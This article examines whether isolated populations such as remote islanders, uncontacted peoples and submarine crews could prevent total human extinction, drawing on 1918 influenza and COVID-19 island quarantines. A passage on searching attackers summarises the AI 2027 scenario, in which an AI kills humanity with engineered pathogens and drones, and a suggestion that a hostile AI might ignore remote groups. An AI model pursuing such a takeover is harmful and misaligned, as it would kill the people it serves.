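# Isolated human populations as barriers to total extinction

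## What isolation means and why it matters for extinction

Isolated human populations are groups cut off, permanently or temporarily, from the movement of people, goods or information that links the rest of the world. They include the inhabitants of remote islands, Indigenous peoples who avoid outsiders, winter crews at Antarctic research stations, merchant sailors far from port, and submariners. They make up a tiny share of humanity, but writers on global catastrophes are interested in them because the human species would not be extinct if some of them survived an event that killed everyone else.

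A disaster that killed 999 of every thousand people would still leave about eight million alive. Total extinction would require the death of every human being, or of so many that no surviving group could continue. Anyone who argues that an event would cause total extinction therefore has to explain what would happen to islanders and submarine crews as well as to people in cities.

### The claim and its two steps

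*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence: people can prevent a catastrophe, respond to it before it becomes global, or outlast it. The third layer depends on how widely people are scattered. Some people go months without outside contact, and others hold several years' worth of food. To cause extinction, according to the paper, a catastrophe "must kill everybody, or prevent a long-term recovery".

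The case for isolated populations has two steps. First, some isolated group must survive the event. Second, that group must feed itself, raise children and keep going for generations without outside help. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), uses the same two conditions. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave the remainder unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. He calls this "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination, though this is his judgement and not a measurement.

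Either step can fail even when the other would have held. An island of a few hundred farming and fishing families might be able to carry on for centuries if the rest of the world vanished, yet one ship carrying a sufficiently lethal infection could end that community in weeks. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, call the people on such a ship unintentional aggressors. Uncontacted peoples, who have no permanent relationship with outsiders, are at greater risk because the isolation that keeps infections away also leaves them less able to survive one. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, points out that many of them are vulnerable to diseases that most other people resist.

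The second step fails alone when people survive the event but later die out. An all-male submarine crew might survive a pandemic that killed everyone ashore, but the species would end when they died. Survivors who are too scattered can also die out, though more slowly. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes that a hundred people living close together could preserve humanity, but that survivors spread thinly across the Earth, with no means of reaching one another, might have to number many thousands. A mailing-list post, *homo sapiens as endangered species*, claims that a population of under 2,000 that is bound to die out may still last for centuries, and that some small Pacific island populations did die out. The post is weak evidence, but it is right that a group can be alive long after the event and still be on its way to extinction.

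Only one group has to survive the event and then continue, which gives the claim most of its appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 50% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 10% chance of continuing, for an overall chance of 5%. If there are a hundred such groups and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If a single circumstance determines the fate of all hundred, that chance stays at 95%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats many supposedly separate protections at once. A long list of isolated groups therefore proves little until someone has asked what could kill all of them in the same way.

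### Where the idea comes from

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), an article mainly about the cost of preventing asteroid impacts, proposed refuges on Earth as a possibly cheaper alternative to refuges in space. Matheny noted that fewer than a hundred founders first settled the Americas and Polynesia. A hundred survivors would need thousands of years to repopulate the planet, which he considered a small setback compared with extinction.

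Matheny took the figure of a hundred from Hanson, an economist whose chapter circulated as a manuscript in 2007 and appeared in a book the next year. Hanson's reference point was the estimate that groups of about seventy people colonised both Polynesia and the New World. He rounded this up and admitted that the result was somewhat arbitrary. (How many people a group really needs is a separate subject, that of the minimum viable population.)

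His more lasting contribution was a model of why differences between people matter. For wars and several other kinds of disaster, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law: the chance that an event exceeds a given severity falls steadily as the severity rises, without dropping off sharply. Nobody has data on events that killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to guess how the curve behaves there, and he compared two guesses. In the first, a person's fate depends almost entirely on the strength of the disaster. Deaths then climb with severity until they reach the whole population, and with his numbers an event that kills everyone has a chance of about one in a thousand each year. The second guess lets people differ in their ability to survive. Where *S* is the severity, *T* the total population and *D* the number killed, he sets

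1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

so that deaths approach the total population more and more slowly. Doubling an already enormous severity only halves the number of survivors. On this version the chance of an event that kills everyone falls below one in three million a year.

The two rates differ only because of the assumption about variation, and geographic distance is the first source of variation on Hanson's list. The second version gives a chance of one in 500,000 a year that fewer than a hundred people remain, which he assumes is too few for the species to survive. In at least five out of six cases of extinction, then, somebody is still alive after the disaster and the social collapse that follows it. Halving the number of people needed would cut the yearly chance of extinction by about a quarter. Hanson called all this a "very crude and initial analysis", and the rates deserve no more trust than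 that, because they come from a curve fitted to wars and extrapolated far beyond any war on record.

Both men concluded that refuges should be built. Hanson suggested stocking one with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and Matheny remarked that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity. Eight years later, Beckstead replied that people in roughly that position already exist. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than a hundred and can stay under water for over ninety days. The advocacy organisation Survival International had counted more than a hundred "largely uncontacted" peoples who already know how to live without modern infrastructure. Beckstead argued that these groups weaken the case for new shelters because they already provide some of the same protection. He thought it would be very hard for the kind of catastrophe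 a shelter could help with to kill all of the uncontacted peoples at once, but he offered this as an intuition and did not examine the groups one by one.

### Three kinds of isolation

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) listed isolation, secrecy and self-sufficiency as separate requirements for a good refuge, though people commonly speak of isolation as a single quality that a place has more or less of. The same distinctions apply to groups that nobody designed as refuges.

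Contact isolation means few or no people arrive, so the infections and conflicts they could bring rarely reach the group. Supply isolation means the group lives without goods from outside. Concealment means outsiders do not know where the group is or cannot easily find it. A group can have any one of these without the others. Remoteness often produces some of each, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

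During the COVID-19 pandemic, Western Australia and China shut out travellers and held infections down while continuing to trade heavily, according to the Society for Risk Analysis in *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). They had contact isolation without supply isolation. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have both, because they repel visitors and live on what their island and its waters provide. They are not concealed, however, since every chart of the region marks the island. The crew of a submarine on patrol is very well concealed but depends on food loaded at a dock.

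A fourth property is endurance, the length of time a group can keep its members alive without resupply. It is easy to confuse with supply isolation. A crew living on a full storeroom receives nothing from outside for months, but it depends on outside goods as much as a city does, since its supplies were delivered in advance. A group that grows, catches or gathers all it needs has no fixed limit on its endurance. The table rates a typical case of each kind of group, but individual islands, ships and peoples differ a good deal.

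| Group | Contact isolation | Supply isolation | Concealment | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote island community | Moderate: ships or aircraft call, but islanders can turn them away | Low to moderate: some local food, but imported fuel and medicine | Low | From months to indefinite, depending on local food |
| Uncontacted people | High, unless outsiders intrude | High | Partial: outsiders often know the region but not the camps | Indefinite while the land supports them |
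| Antarctic winter-over crew | High in winter, low in summer | Low: lives on stores delivered earlier | Low: the station's position is public | The winter, plus any reserve |
| Cargo ship at sea | High between ports, low in port | Low | Low: the ship normally broadcasts its position | Weeks to a few months |
| Submerged submarine | High | Low: lives on stores loaded in port | High | About three months |

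No group in the table rates high on everything. The uncontacted peoples come closest, but they have the least access to information. Islanders who hear of an epidemic abroad can close the harbour before it arrives. Uncontacted peoples get no such warning and rely on the separation they already keep for their own reasons.

A group can also gradually lose its supply isolation without moving. Turchin and Green give the example of far northern peoples whose skills might let them survive an ice age. Once such a people depends on rifles and motor boats and loses its older ways of hunting and travelling, it is less likely to survive the collapse of the outside world.

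### Communities, crews and shelters

Islanders and uncontacted peoples, the first two rows of the table, form permanent communities, with children, old people and a way of getting a living where they are. Winter-over crews, sailors and submariners are working adults who arrived with their supplies and have to go back. A permanent community may not have to move to survive the event and continue afterwards. A crew that survives has to find somewhere to land, something to eat there and, in most cases, other people. Turchin and Green note that submarine crews would eventually need a place to dock, and they propose prepared islands for this purpose.

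Crews could still affect the outcome. Individuals come and go, but thousands of ships are at sea at any moment, so some people will always be afloat when a sudden catastrophe happens. Baum and his colleagues wanted their refuges to be continuously occupied for the same reason, since nobody can count on a warning. Ships may also do harm. Turchin and Green expect that vessels could wander for months after a catastrophe, some carrying infected people who would be looking for islands that had so far escaped.

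Shelters built for survival differ from populations that are isolated for other reasons. Beckstead describes Swiss communal bunkers with several months of food, and a private American company that advertised underground structures able to protect between eight and 200 adults for up to five years. People enter such shelters because they expect a disaster, and estimates of how well the shelters would work come largely from their design. Islanders, uncontacted peoples and crews are isolated by geography, choice or work, and researchers can examine records of epidemics that did or did not reach them, deliveries that failed, and populations that grew from a few founders or disappeared. These records concern the effects of isolation itself, whereas a bunker's performance depends mostly on its walls and supplies.

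### Blind catastrophes and searching attackers

The value of each kind of isolation depends on the threat. A natural pandemic travels with its carriers, so contact isolation can protect against it directly. It does little against soot or dust that darkens the sky, because winds spread the particles, and stored or unusual food would matter more. Concealment makes no difference to either disaster, because both are blind catastrophes, which strike without regard to where survivors are. It may matter afterwards, when hungry survivors go looking for supplies. Hanson thought that a refuge might need to be isolated, well defended or secret to withstand looters.

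A searching attacker is an agent that intends to kill everyone, looks for survivors and changes its approach when some remain. Looters are not searching attackers, because they want food, and some armed enemies are not either. Turchin and Green imagine an army of military drones that receives a wrong command or a computer virus and begins to attack people indiscriminately. Islanders with no drones nearby could wait until the machines ran out of fuel and ammunition. They would be in much the same position as in a blind catastrophe, because nothing would be searching for them.

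A fuller example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. In one branch, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, quotes and disputes the passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), and considers the biological part far from certain to work. The story is not evidence that drones could find a submarine, but it separates two stages that discussions of extinction often combine. The infection spreads from person to person, so contact isolation would protect against it much as it would against a natural epidemic. To survive the drones, a group would need concealment or some means of defence.

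Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might also decide that small groups in remote places are not worth the resources needed to find them, so long as they pose no immediate risk to its interests. They add that this decision could change over time.

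## Island quarantines in the 1918 influenza pandemic

The 1918 influenza pandemic was close to a natural experiment on whether isolation protects islands from a virus spreading elsewhere. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, estimates that it killed between 50 and 100 million people, or 3 to 5% of humanity, most of them in the last six months of 1918. Travellers carried the virus along trade routes to nearly every inhabited region, but a few places kept it out for months or years. These places are useful evidence on contact isolation because officials recorded when ships arrived, whom they let ashore and how many people died afterwards.

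### The two Samoas

In 1918 New Zealand and the United States governed separate parts of the Samoan islands, in the South Pacific. New Zealand had taken Western Samoa from Germany in 1914, and the US Navy ran American Samoa, the smaller eastern part, from its harbour at Pago Pago. Less than 50 km of sea separates the two, and Samoans crossed it freely for funerals, births and marriages. Because the territories shared a culture but had different governments, they make a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers expose one group and spare another.

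The steamer *Talune* carried influenza from Auckland to Fiji, Western Samoa and Tonga in turn on its monthly supply run. It reached Apia, the capital of Western Samoa, on 7 November according to McLane, though NZHistory's *Influenza hits Samoa* gives the 4th. The acting port officer did not know that Auckland had a severe epidemic, and he let the passengers ashore, including six who were seriously ill. Others in Apia may have known more, because *Influenza at Samoa*, a newspaper report of January 1919, relays a letter from an American resident who wrote that news of the influenza had arrived about a week before the ship.

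Within seven days the disease was epidemic on Upolu, the main island, and it soon spread to neighbouring Savai'i. A British official report, transcribed on the forum FluTrackers, gives 7,542 deaths by the end of 1918 in a population of 30,738, or 24.5%. NZHistory gives a later estimate of 8,500 deaths, or 22%, which implies a population of about 39,000, so the two sources differ more on population than on deaths.

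John Poyer, the naval commandant who governed American Samoa, had no instructions from Washington. At the end of October he ordered a quarantine on all traffic from outside, based on newspapers that came by ship and daily radio briefings. The first test came on 3 November, when the mail steamer *Sonoma* arrived from San Francisco after fourteen influenza cases and one death on the voyage. Poyer's staff put two people who still had pneumonia into strict isolation ashore. They held the passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days, took their temperatures and fumigated their belongings. No one else landed, and nobody in the territory caught influenza.

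On 23 November, after radio reports from the American consul in Apia, Poyer extended the quarantine to every vessel from Western Samoa. A few days later Robert Logan, the New Zealand officer governing the territory, sent his own boat with mail for San Francisco. Poyer met it outside the harbour and told its master, from two boat-lengths away, that any landing would mean five days' quarantine for the crew and the mail. The boat took the mail back, and Logan soon broke off radio contact. His administration never answered an offer of medical help from American Samoa, so three doctors and almost thirty trained assistants went unused during the epidemic in Western Samoa.

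People in Western Samoa set out in ocean-going canoes to seek shelter in American Samoa, to the east (Shanks and Brundage 2012, *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic*). According to McLane, one missed landing on a secluded beach would have undone all the work in the harbour, but the Navy had too few people to watch the coast. With the backing of three district chiefs, American Samoans patrolled the waters themselves and sent every boat to Pago Pago for quarantine. McLane argues that the chiefs could do this because the Navy had left them in charge of local affairs, whereas Western Samoa's German rulers had ignored or absorbed the traditional leaders.

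The quarantine stayed in force until 1921, and McLane finds no death in the territory that fits the 1918 influenza. Some of its children did die, but they were at mission schools on Upolu.

In 1911 measles got through a rigid quarantine at Pago Pago and killed 24 of every thousand people on Tutuila, the main island. Poyer had better information in 1918 and few ships to deal with, since only 55 to 65 a year had arrived from overseas just before the war. The territory also had no merchant community to oppose a closure. McLane still thinks that "a bit of ill-luck" could have given American Samoa the fate of its neighbour.

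### Eleven Pacific jurisdictions

A single pair of islands could differ by chance, so a wider comparison is more informative. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, searched medical databases and national archives and found border control information for 11 of 25 jurisdictions. They counted a maritime quarantine as strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them disembark. Four jurisdictions met this standard, holding people for five or seven days. The table compares them with four that had partial controls or none. Some of its arrival dates come from McLane.

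| Jurisdiction | Border control | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Continental Australia | Strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, applied in Australian ports | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | Nothing systematic | October 1918 | 7.4 |
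| Fiji | Partial | November 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | *Talune* passengers landed freely | November 1918 | 220 |

(McLeod and colleagues also print a rate of 840 for Tonga. This must be an error, since they name Western Samoa as the worst-hit country or territory on record.)

The arrival dates are stronger evidence than the death rates. Influenza reached all four jurisdictions with strict controls later than the others. Partial controls failed in Fiji and Tahiti, where officials released passengers who seemed well without holding them. The death rates are harder to interpret because immunity, poverty and crowding probably account for much of the variation, and McLeod and colleagues lacked the records to separate these from the effect of quarantine. New Zealand, for example, had no systematic border control but lost 7.4 people per thousand, much closer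 to Australia's rate than to Western Samoa's.

McLeod and colleagues think remoteness alone is unlikely to explain why some islands escaped the pandemic, because so few places in the Pacific did. They could identify only one area with no reported arrival of influenza between 1918 and 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. For the shorter period of 1918–19, Shanks and Brundage give remoteness a larger role and think it probably spared the Solomon Islands, the New Hebrides and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands.

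The four successes were also less independent than they look. New Caledonia was protected because Australia held ships for seven days before they sailed there. *Back to the Future*, a review of research on the 1918 pandemic, notes that the Australian quarantine indirectly helped to protect other Pacific islands that relied on Australian supply ships. If that quarantine had failed in October 1918, several islands would probably have lost their protection together.

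Most countries that tried maritime quarantine in 1918 failed. According to the same review, either the virus had entered before governments acted, or infected people without symptoms got through. Slow ships helped the countries that succeeded. According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, ships were often at sea so long that the infection on board had probably died out before they reached port. Air travel has removed that advantage. By 2009 airlines served every Pacific territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* calls timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. Border closures during the COVID-19 pandemic later tested that judgement.

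Quarantine also suited influenza, because the virus reached the islands only when an infected person did. Guards on the beaches could keep it out as long as they controlled every landing. They could not have kept out an infection carried by migrating birds or the wind, so the experience of 1918 does not show how islands would fare against one.

### When the quarantines ended

New Caledonia had influenza deaths, although popular accounts often say that it and American Samoa had none. Ships from Sydney and Wallis Island brought influenza to New Caledonia in July 1921. Shanks and Brundage report that about 80% of the local inhabitants and 42% of the Europeans fell ill, and that 34 people died in a population of about 33,000. That is roughly one death per thousand, against about 160 per thousand in French Polynesia in 1918.

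American Samoa escaped influenza only during the pandemic years. McLeod and colleagues date its arrival to 1920 and found no recorded deaths among about 8,000 people. Shanks and Brundage date it to 1926, when at least a quarter of the islanders fell ill and about one in a thousand died. McLane accepts that a milder variant may have entered in late 1920, but the date of arrival remains uncertain because nobody at the time could identify strains.

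Delaying the virus's arrival therefore seems to have saved lives as well as postponed illness, though nobody has established how. McLeod and colleagues call it possible but poorly supported that the virus had weakened by the time it arrived. Shanks and Brundage thought that the epidemics of 1918 in Western Samoa and 1926 in American Samoa differed so much that different influenza viruses must have caused them. In *The unusually diverse mortality patterns in the Pacific region* (2018), however, Shanks, Wilson and colleagues consider that a single pandemic strain probably affected all the islands up to July 1921.

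Other islands that escaped in 1918 did much worse when influenza later arrived. Rotuma, north of Fiji, stopped all shipping from November 1918 to February 1919 and stayed free of the disease, but lost 3.8% of its people to influenza and pneumonia in 1927–28. On Jaluit, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, an epidemic in 1931 killed 140 people, about 8.6% of the population. Niue lost about 4% in 1944, after construction of a wartime airfield sharply increased contact with outsiders. Shanks and Brundage suggest that people in American Samoa and New Caledonia, which were established colonial outposts, had better-prepared immune systems because they had already been exposed to more respiratory infections. They acknowledge that records on small islands were patchy and that, without laboratory tests, some "influenza" may have been something else. If they are right, the islands that were hardest for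 a virus to reach were also those where it was deadliest once it arrived.

The 1918 quarantines only had to last until a milder epidemic replaced the first one. In a pandemic lethal enough to threaten extinction, the virus might never become milder, and an island would have to turn people away until no carrier could reach it. American Samoa kept its quarantine rules for more than two years, but throughout that time it had the support of mail steamers, a navy and a functioning outside world.

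### Escape communities in the United States and Alaska

Some communities that could not close a national border also escaped. *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) identifies six American communities that had few cases and no more than one death while their precautions were in force during the second wave, from September to December 1918. They included a naval training station of about 6,000 people on Yerba Buena Island in San Francisco Bay, the mountain town of Gunnison in Colorado, a tuberculosis sanatorium, a school for the blind and a Vermont village of 737 people.

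Yerba Buena and Gunnison practised what Markel and colleagues call protective sequestration, in which a healthy community shuts itself in before the infection arrives. Residents may not leave, and visitors may enter only with the authorities' permission and after a quarantine. The naval station at Yerba Buena closed from 23 September to 21 November and had no cases. Gunnison closed its whole county from 31 October to 20 January. The town had no cases, and the surrounding county had two, one of them fatal. Both communities had watched the epidemic move west for weeks, so they had time to prepare.

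The study selected communities that had escaped the disease, so it does not show how many others took the same steps and were infected anyway. Markel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove precautions saved any of the six. They think the case is strongest for Yerba Buena and possibly Gunnison, and they attribute the Vermont village's escape to its remoteness, good fortune or the way the virus skipped some places for unknown reasons.

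Quarantines succeeded in some Alaskan communities and failed in others under the same territorial government. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) used newspapers, archives and death certificates to follow 14 places through the first wave. Eight reported no influenza or pneumonia deaths. They had posted armed guards at quarantine stations on the trails and refused entry to outsiders. Fairbanks, a town of about 3,500, kept outsiders out for eighty days. Trails or railways connected the eight to infected towns, so distance alone did not protect them, although a lack of snow that autumn also limited travel. The Alaska Native villages of White Mountain, Elim and Chignik kept the infection out with voluntary quarantines.

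Nome quarantined passengers from the season's last steamship on 20 October but released them three days later because the health officer saw no symptoms. Deaths began after 3 November and reached 334, or 8.5% of the population. People can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill, so a three-day quarantine followed by an inspection was a weak test for infection. Khakurel and colleagues found too little evidence on precautions in the later waves to follow any of these places beyond the winter.

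### Adult deaths in remote populations

In Europe and North America, the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults and fewer old people than expected. One explanation is that people over about thirty had been exposed to a related virus before 1889 and kept some protection. *Geography may explain adult mortality from the 1918-20 influenza pandemic* (Mamelund, 2011) tested this on Arctic and Pacific peoples, who lived too far from cities to have been exposed to most earlier epidemics. Mortality in these populations was extremely high among all adults over thirty, including the old, which fits the explanation. In some communities, up to 90% of the population died.

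Mamelund did not think lack of exposure to one earlier virus could explain losses on that scale. Remote populations had also encountered fewer influenza viruses of other types between 1890 and 1917. Such infections train immune cells to recognise proteins inside the virus, which differ less between strains than those on its surface. He also listed other diseases circulating at the same time, crowding, low genetic variability and a lack of basic care as factors.

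Alaska Natives made up about half of Alaska's population but 83% of all recorded deaths there from 1918 to 1920, according to *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*. Remoteness does not fully explain this toll. *The 1919–21 influenza pandemic in Greenland* reports that death rates in Arctic Sweden and Norway were considerably lower than in Alaska.

Whether a population dies out depends on which people die as much as on how many. In some Arctic communities, parish records show that the only survivors were children aged 5 to 14. Such a community could hardly continue without neighbours to take the children in, and after a global catastrophe there might be none. In Western Samoa most of the dead were between 18 and 50, as McLane notes elsewhere, and Shanks, in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases*, adds that its leaders died at a much higher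 rate than other people. Western Samoa had the highest death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic, yet about three quarters of its people survived. Losses that could have ended a community occurred in much smaller settlements.

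## Islands and remote territories during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested island quarantines again, a century after the 1918 influenza. This time laboratories could identify the virus, and health officials counted cases week by week. Most Pacific governments shut out travellers in early 2020. Many then went two years or more without community transmission, meaning infection between residents rather than cases found among travellers in quarantine.

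### How long the borders held

The virus eventually reached every place in the table below. Most of the dates and death counts for the American-linked islands come from *COVID-19 in the US-affiliated Pacific Islands* (Cash McGinley, Hancock and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the region's situation reports from March 2020 to November 2022. Health workers and officials wrote the accounts of Kiribati, *One response* (Laurie, Leong and colleagues, 2024); Tuvalu, *Responding to COVID-19 on the outer islands of Tuvalu* (Hammad, Faavae and colleagues, 2024); and Pitcairn, *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024). The vaccination figure for the Northern Mariana Islands comes from *How the Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands stalled COVID-19*. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

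| Place | Border closed | First community transmission | Fully vaccinated | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Mariana Islands | Never fully; quarantine on arrival | October 2021, after a few cases in March 2020 | 73% of the population | 41 |
| Palau | March 2020 | 13 January 2022 | 98% of those eligible | 7 |
| Kiribati | Early 2020 | January 2022 | 57% of adults | — |
| American Samoa | April 2020 | February 2022 | 85% of the population by November 2022 | 34 |
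| Tonga | Still closed in January 2022 | Early 2022 | — | — |
| Pitcairn | March 2020 | July 2022 (two contacts of arrivals) | Nearly all residents | 0 |
| Federated States of Micronesia | March 2020 | July to September 2022, by state | 64–78% of the population, by state, in November 2022 | 58 |
| Marshall Islands | By March 2020 | August 2022 | 63% of the population by November 2022 | 17 |
| Tuvalu | March 2020 | November 2022 | — | 1 |
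| Tokelau | — | By July 2023 | About 96% of those eligible | 0 |

Infected travellers often arrived long before the virus spread locally. Micronesia recorded its first case in January 2021, according to the *Multi-country case study on school health policy and its implementation*, and the Marshall Islands recorded its first in October 2020. Neither had community transmission until the middle of 2022, so their quarantine facilities contained imported infections for a year and a half or longer.

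Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,500 people, was among the last places in the world to record a case. Pacific Island Times (2022) reported that officials on Atafu found five infected people in quarantine in December 2022. They were from a ship whose passengers had attended a wedding in Samoa. The vaccination figure in the table is from the Australian broadcaster SBS. Nauru and Niue had their first cases in the spring of 2022 and recorded one death between them.

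### How governments controlled entry

Islands that closed their borders still had to let some people through, because residents were stuck abroad and patients needed hospitals that the islands lacked. *Lessons from COVID-19-free Vanuatu* reports that Vanuatu brought home 1,522 people on fourteen flights between 27 May and 23 June 2020 and quarantined them all in hotels for 14 days. Eleven of the flights landed in the last five days of that period.

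Most of the American-linked islands quarantined travellers twice. Travellers first stayed in a facility in Guam or Honolulu, where staff tested them several times, then flew home and entered a second facility for more tests. Each stay lasted from 3 to 21 days, depending on the place and the date. The second quarantine could detect infections that the first had missed or that travellers had caught on the way.

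Pitcairn, a British territory in the South Pacific with fewer than 40 residents, has no airport. Passengers had to quarantine and take a laboratory test before boarding the supply ship, quarantine again at sea and on arrival, and take a rapid test. The island sent only one patient to hospital in Tahiti in 2020.

Tuvalu also restricted travel between its own islands. The government told people living on the main island, Funafuti, to go back to their home islands and forbade them to return, which raised the outer islands' population by 35%. The government boat kept carrying fuel, food and medicine. Each outer island set its own rules for passengers and crew, typically a test before departure and quarantine on arrival, and some admitted only their own residents and health workers.

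### How the barriers failed

In American Samoa, the Marshall Islands and all four states of Micronesia, the virus escaped from quarantine facilities. In American Samoa and the Marshall Islands, infected travellers gave it to quarantine workers, who passed it on outside. Fiji's second wave, in 2021, also began with a breach at a border facility, according to *Practice, benefits, and impact of personal protective equipment (PPE) during COVID-19 pandemic*.

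Each infected person admitted to an island's quarantine facility brings a small risk of an outbreak outside it. If that risk were 1%, for example, the chance of no outbreak after a hundred infected arrivals would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. An earlier stage of quarantine elsewhere keeps the number of infected arrivals low. American Samoa dropped its Honolulu stage in September 2021, and more cases were then found in its own facility until the virus escaped in February 2022. The Marshall Islands made the same change in June 2022 and had an outbreak in August. Micronesia gradually shortened its quarantine stays in Guam and planned to end quarantine on 1 August 2022, but the virus escaped in two of its states shortly before then.

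Kiribati's border controls failed with its first chartered flight in two years. All 54 passengers had been vaccinated, repeatedly tested and quarantined in Fiji, yet 36 tested positive when they landed. Staff isolated them, but cases appeared in the community early in the quarantine period, and the virus soon spread widely on South Tarawa, where about half the population lives. Laurie and colleagues do not explain how so many infected people boarded the flight. People who quarantine and travel together can infect one another after their last negative test, so two rounds of quarantine give less than twice the protection of one if the whole group shares rooms and a cabin.

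A disaster unrelated to the virus ended Tonga's isolation. On 15 January 2022, while the border was closed, an undersea volcano erupted and caused a tsunami. Sifa, Fusi and colleagues (2023) report in *Tonga national emergency medical team response to the 2022 Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha’apai* that the country needed outside help. Medical Xpress (2022) attributed Tonga's first outbreak to the international aid it accepted. The eruption had also broken an undersea cable, so the government was reaching residents mainly by radio.

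Ships brought the virus to Pitcairn. In July 2022, two returning residents tested negative before they left the supply ship, then positive on shore later that day. They infected two close contacts, and the virus spread no further. In April 2023, after visits from several cruise ships and yachts, about half the island's people tested positive. Cruise ships can still carry infections to very remote places. TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) lists a hantavirus case on Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, linked to an outbreak aboard the ship *Hondius*.

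Some governments reopened by choice once they had vaccinated most people. Palau ended mandatory quarantine in July 2021, when 95% of adults had completed their vaccinations, and had no documented community transmission for another six months (*Patient Characteristics During Early Transmission of SARS-CoV-2, Palau, January 13–February 24, 2022*). Pitcairn officially reopened in March 2022 after residents had debated the health and economic risks. *Expert perspectives on priorities for supporting health security in the Pacific region* lists the harms of staying closed as lost tourism and government revenue, food insecurity, poorer mental health and interruptions to routine immunisation.

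COVID-19 took much longer to reach Tuvalu than to spread between its islands. Community transmission began on Funafuti in November 2022, and a traveller soon carried the virus to the outer island of Nui. Nearly 500 boarding-school pupils were about to go home for Christmas. By the time medical teams reached the outer islands in December, every island had reported cases, although the closest is at least six hours from Funafuti by boat.

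Palau, Kiribati, American Samoa and Tonga, four of the places in the table, had their first community transmission within a few weeks of one another in early 2022, after nearly two years without any. Omicron, a far more contagious variant, had been spreading worldwide since November 2021, and laboratories identified it in Palau and American Samoa. This was partly a common-cause failure, since one change in the virus raised the risk on every island at once. Palau and American Samoa had also relaxed their rules by then, and the records do not show how much the variant and the relaxed rules each contributed. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands kept stricter rules and avoided community transmission for about six months longer.

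Once the virus arrived, it spread too fast for officials to contain. In Port Vila, the capital of Vanuatu, 52% of the people studied in April 2022 were positive within a few weeks of the first community case, and about nine in ten infections had gone undiagnosed (*High SARS-CoV-2 attack rates in areas with low detection after community transmission*). At the peak in the Marshall Islands, officials recorded new cases in 13% of the population in one week.

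### What the delay gained

Guam kept its border open, with quarantine for much of the time, and was the only one of the American-linked islands with continual community transmission. It reported 407 deaths in a population of about 154,000, or 2.6 per thousand. The Marshall Islands, which had no community transmission until August 2022, reported 17 deaths among about 59,000 people, or 0.3 per thousand.

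The two counts differ partly because Guam's covers more than two and a half years and the Marshall Islands' covers less than four months. Guam can also be compared with itself over time. In its first large wave, in late 2020, weekly cases peaked at 474 per 100,000 people and the number in hospital at 60 per 100,000. In the Omicron wave of early 2022, weekly cases reached 2,972 per 100,000, about six times as many, but the number in hospital peaked at 34 per 100,000. Vaccination came between the two waves, but the variant had also changed and wider testing probably found more mild cases, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to vaccines.

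Islands that delayed the virus also had better treatment. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands had stocked tests and medicines before their first outbreaks, and more than 70 local centres could test people and treat those at high risk on the spot. Doctors gave COVID-19 drugs in 42% of recorded cases in the Marshall Islands and in fewer than 4% in Guam. Cash McGinley and colleagues think closure reduced severe illness and death, but acknowledge they cannot prove this statistically because other differences between the islands may have affected death rates. Preparation did not prevent every avoidable death. In Palau, patients caught the virus in hospital because of poor infection control, and some died.

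### Whether being an island protects

By November 2020, only nine countries had reported no cases, and seven of them were islands. In *Neither gift, nor luck*, Huish (2021) argues that the sea explains little of this. Influenza in 1918 and HIV later both crossed oceans, and many island states have weak border services and health systems. He attributes the islands' success in 2020 to planning, cooperation and public support for the rules.

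He contrasts Palau with Guam, where the governor's health measures had no effect on the large American military population. When the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* arrived with 4,900 people aboard, about 1,000 of whom had tested positive, they quarantined on the island. Guam's government had far less control than Palau's over who came ashore. *Global health security and islands as seen through COVID-19 and vaccination* (Roberts and Kelman, 2022) similarly concludes from examples around the world that how people manage an island's separateness matters far more to health than the separateness itself.

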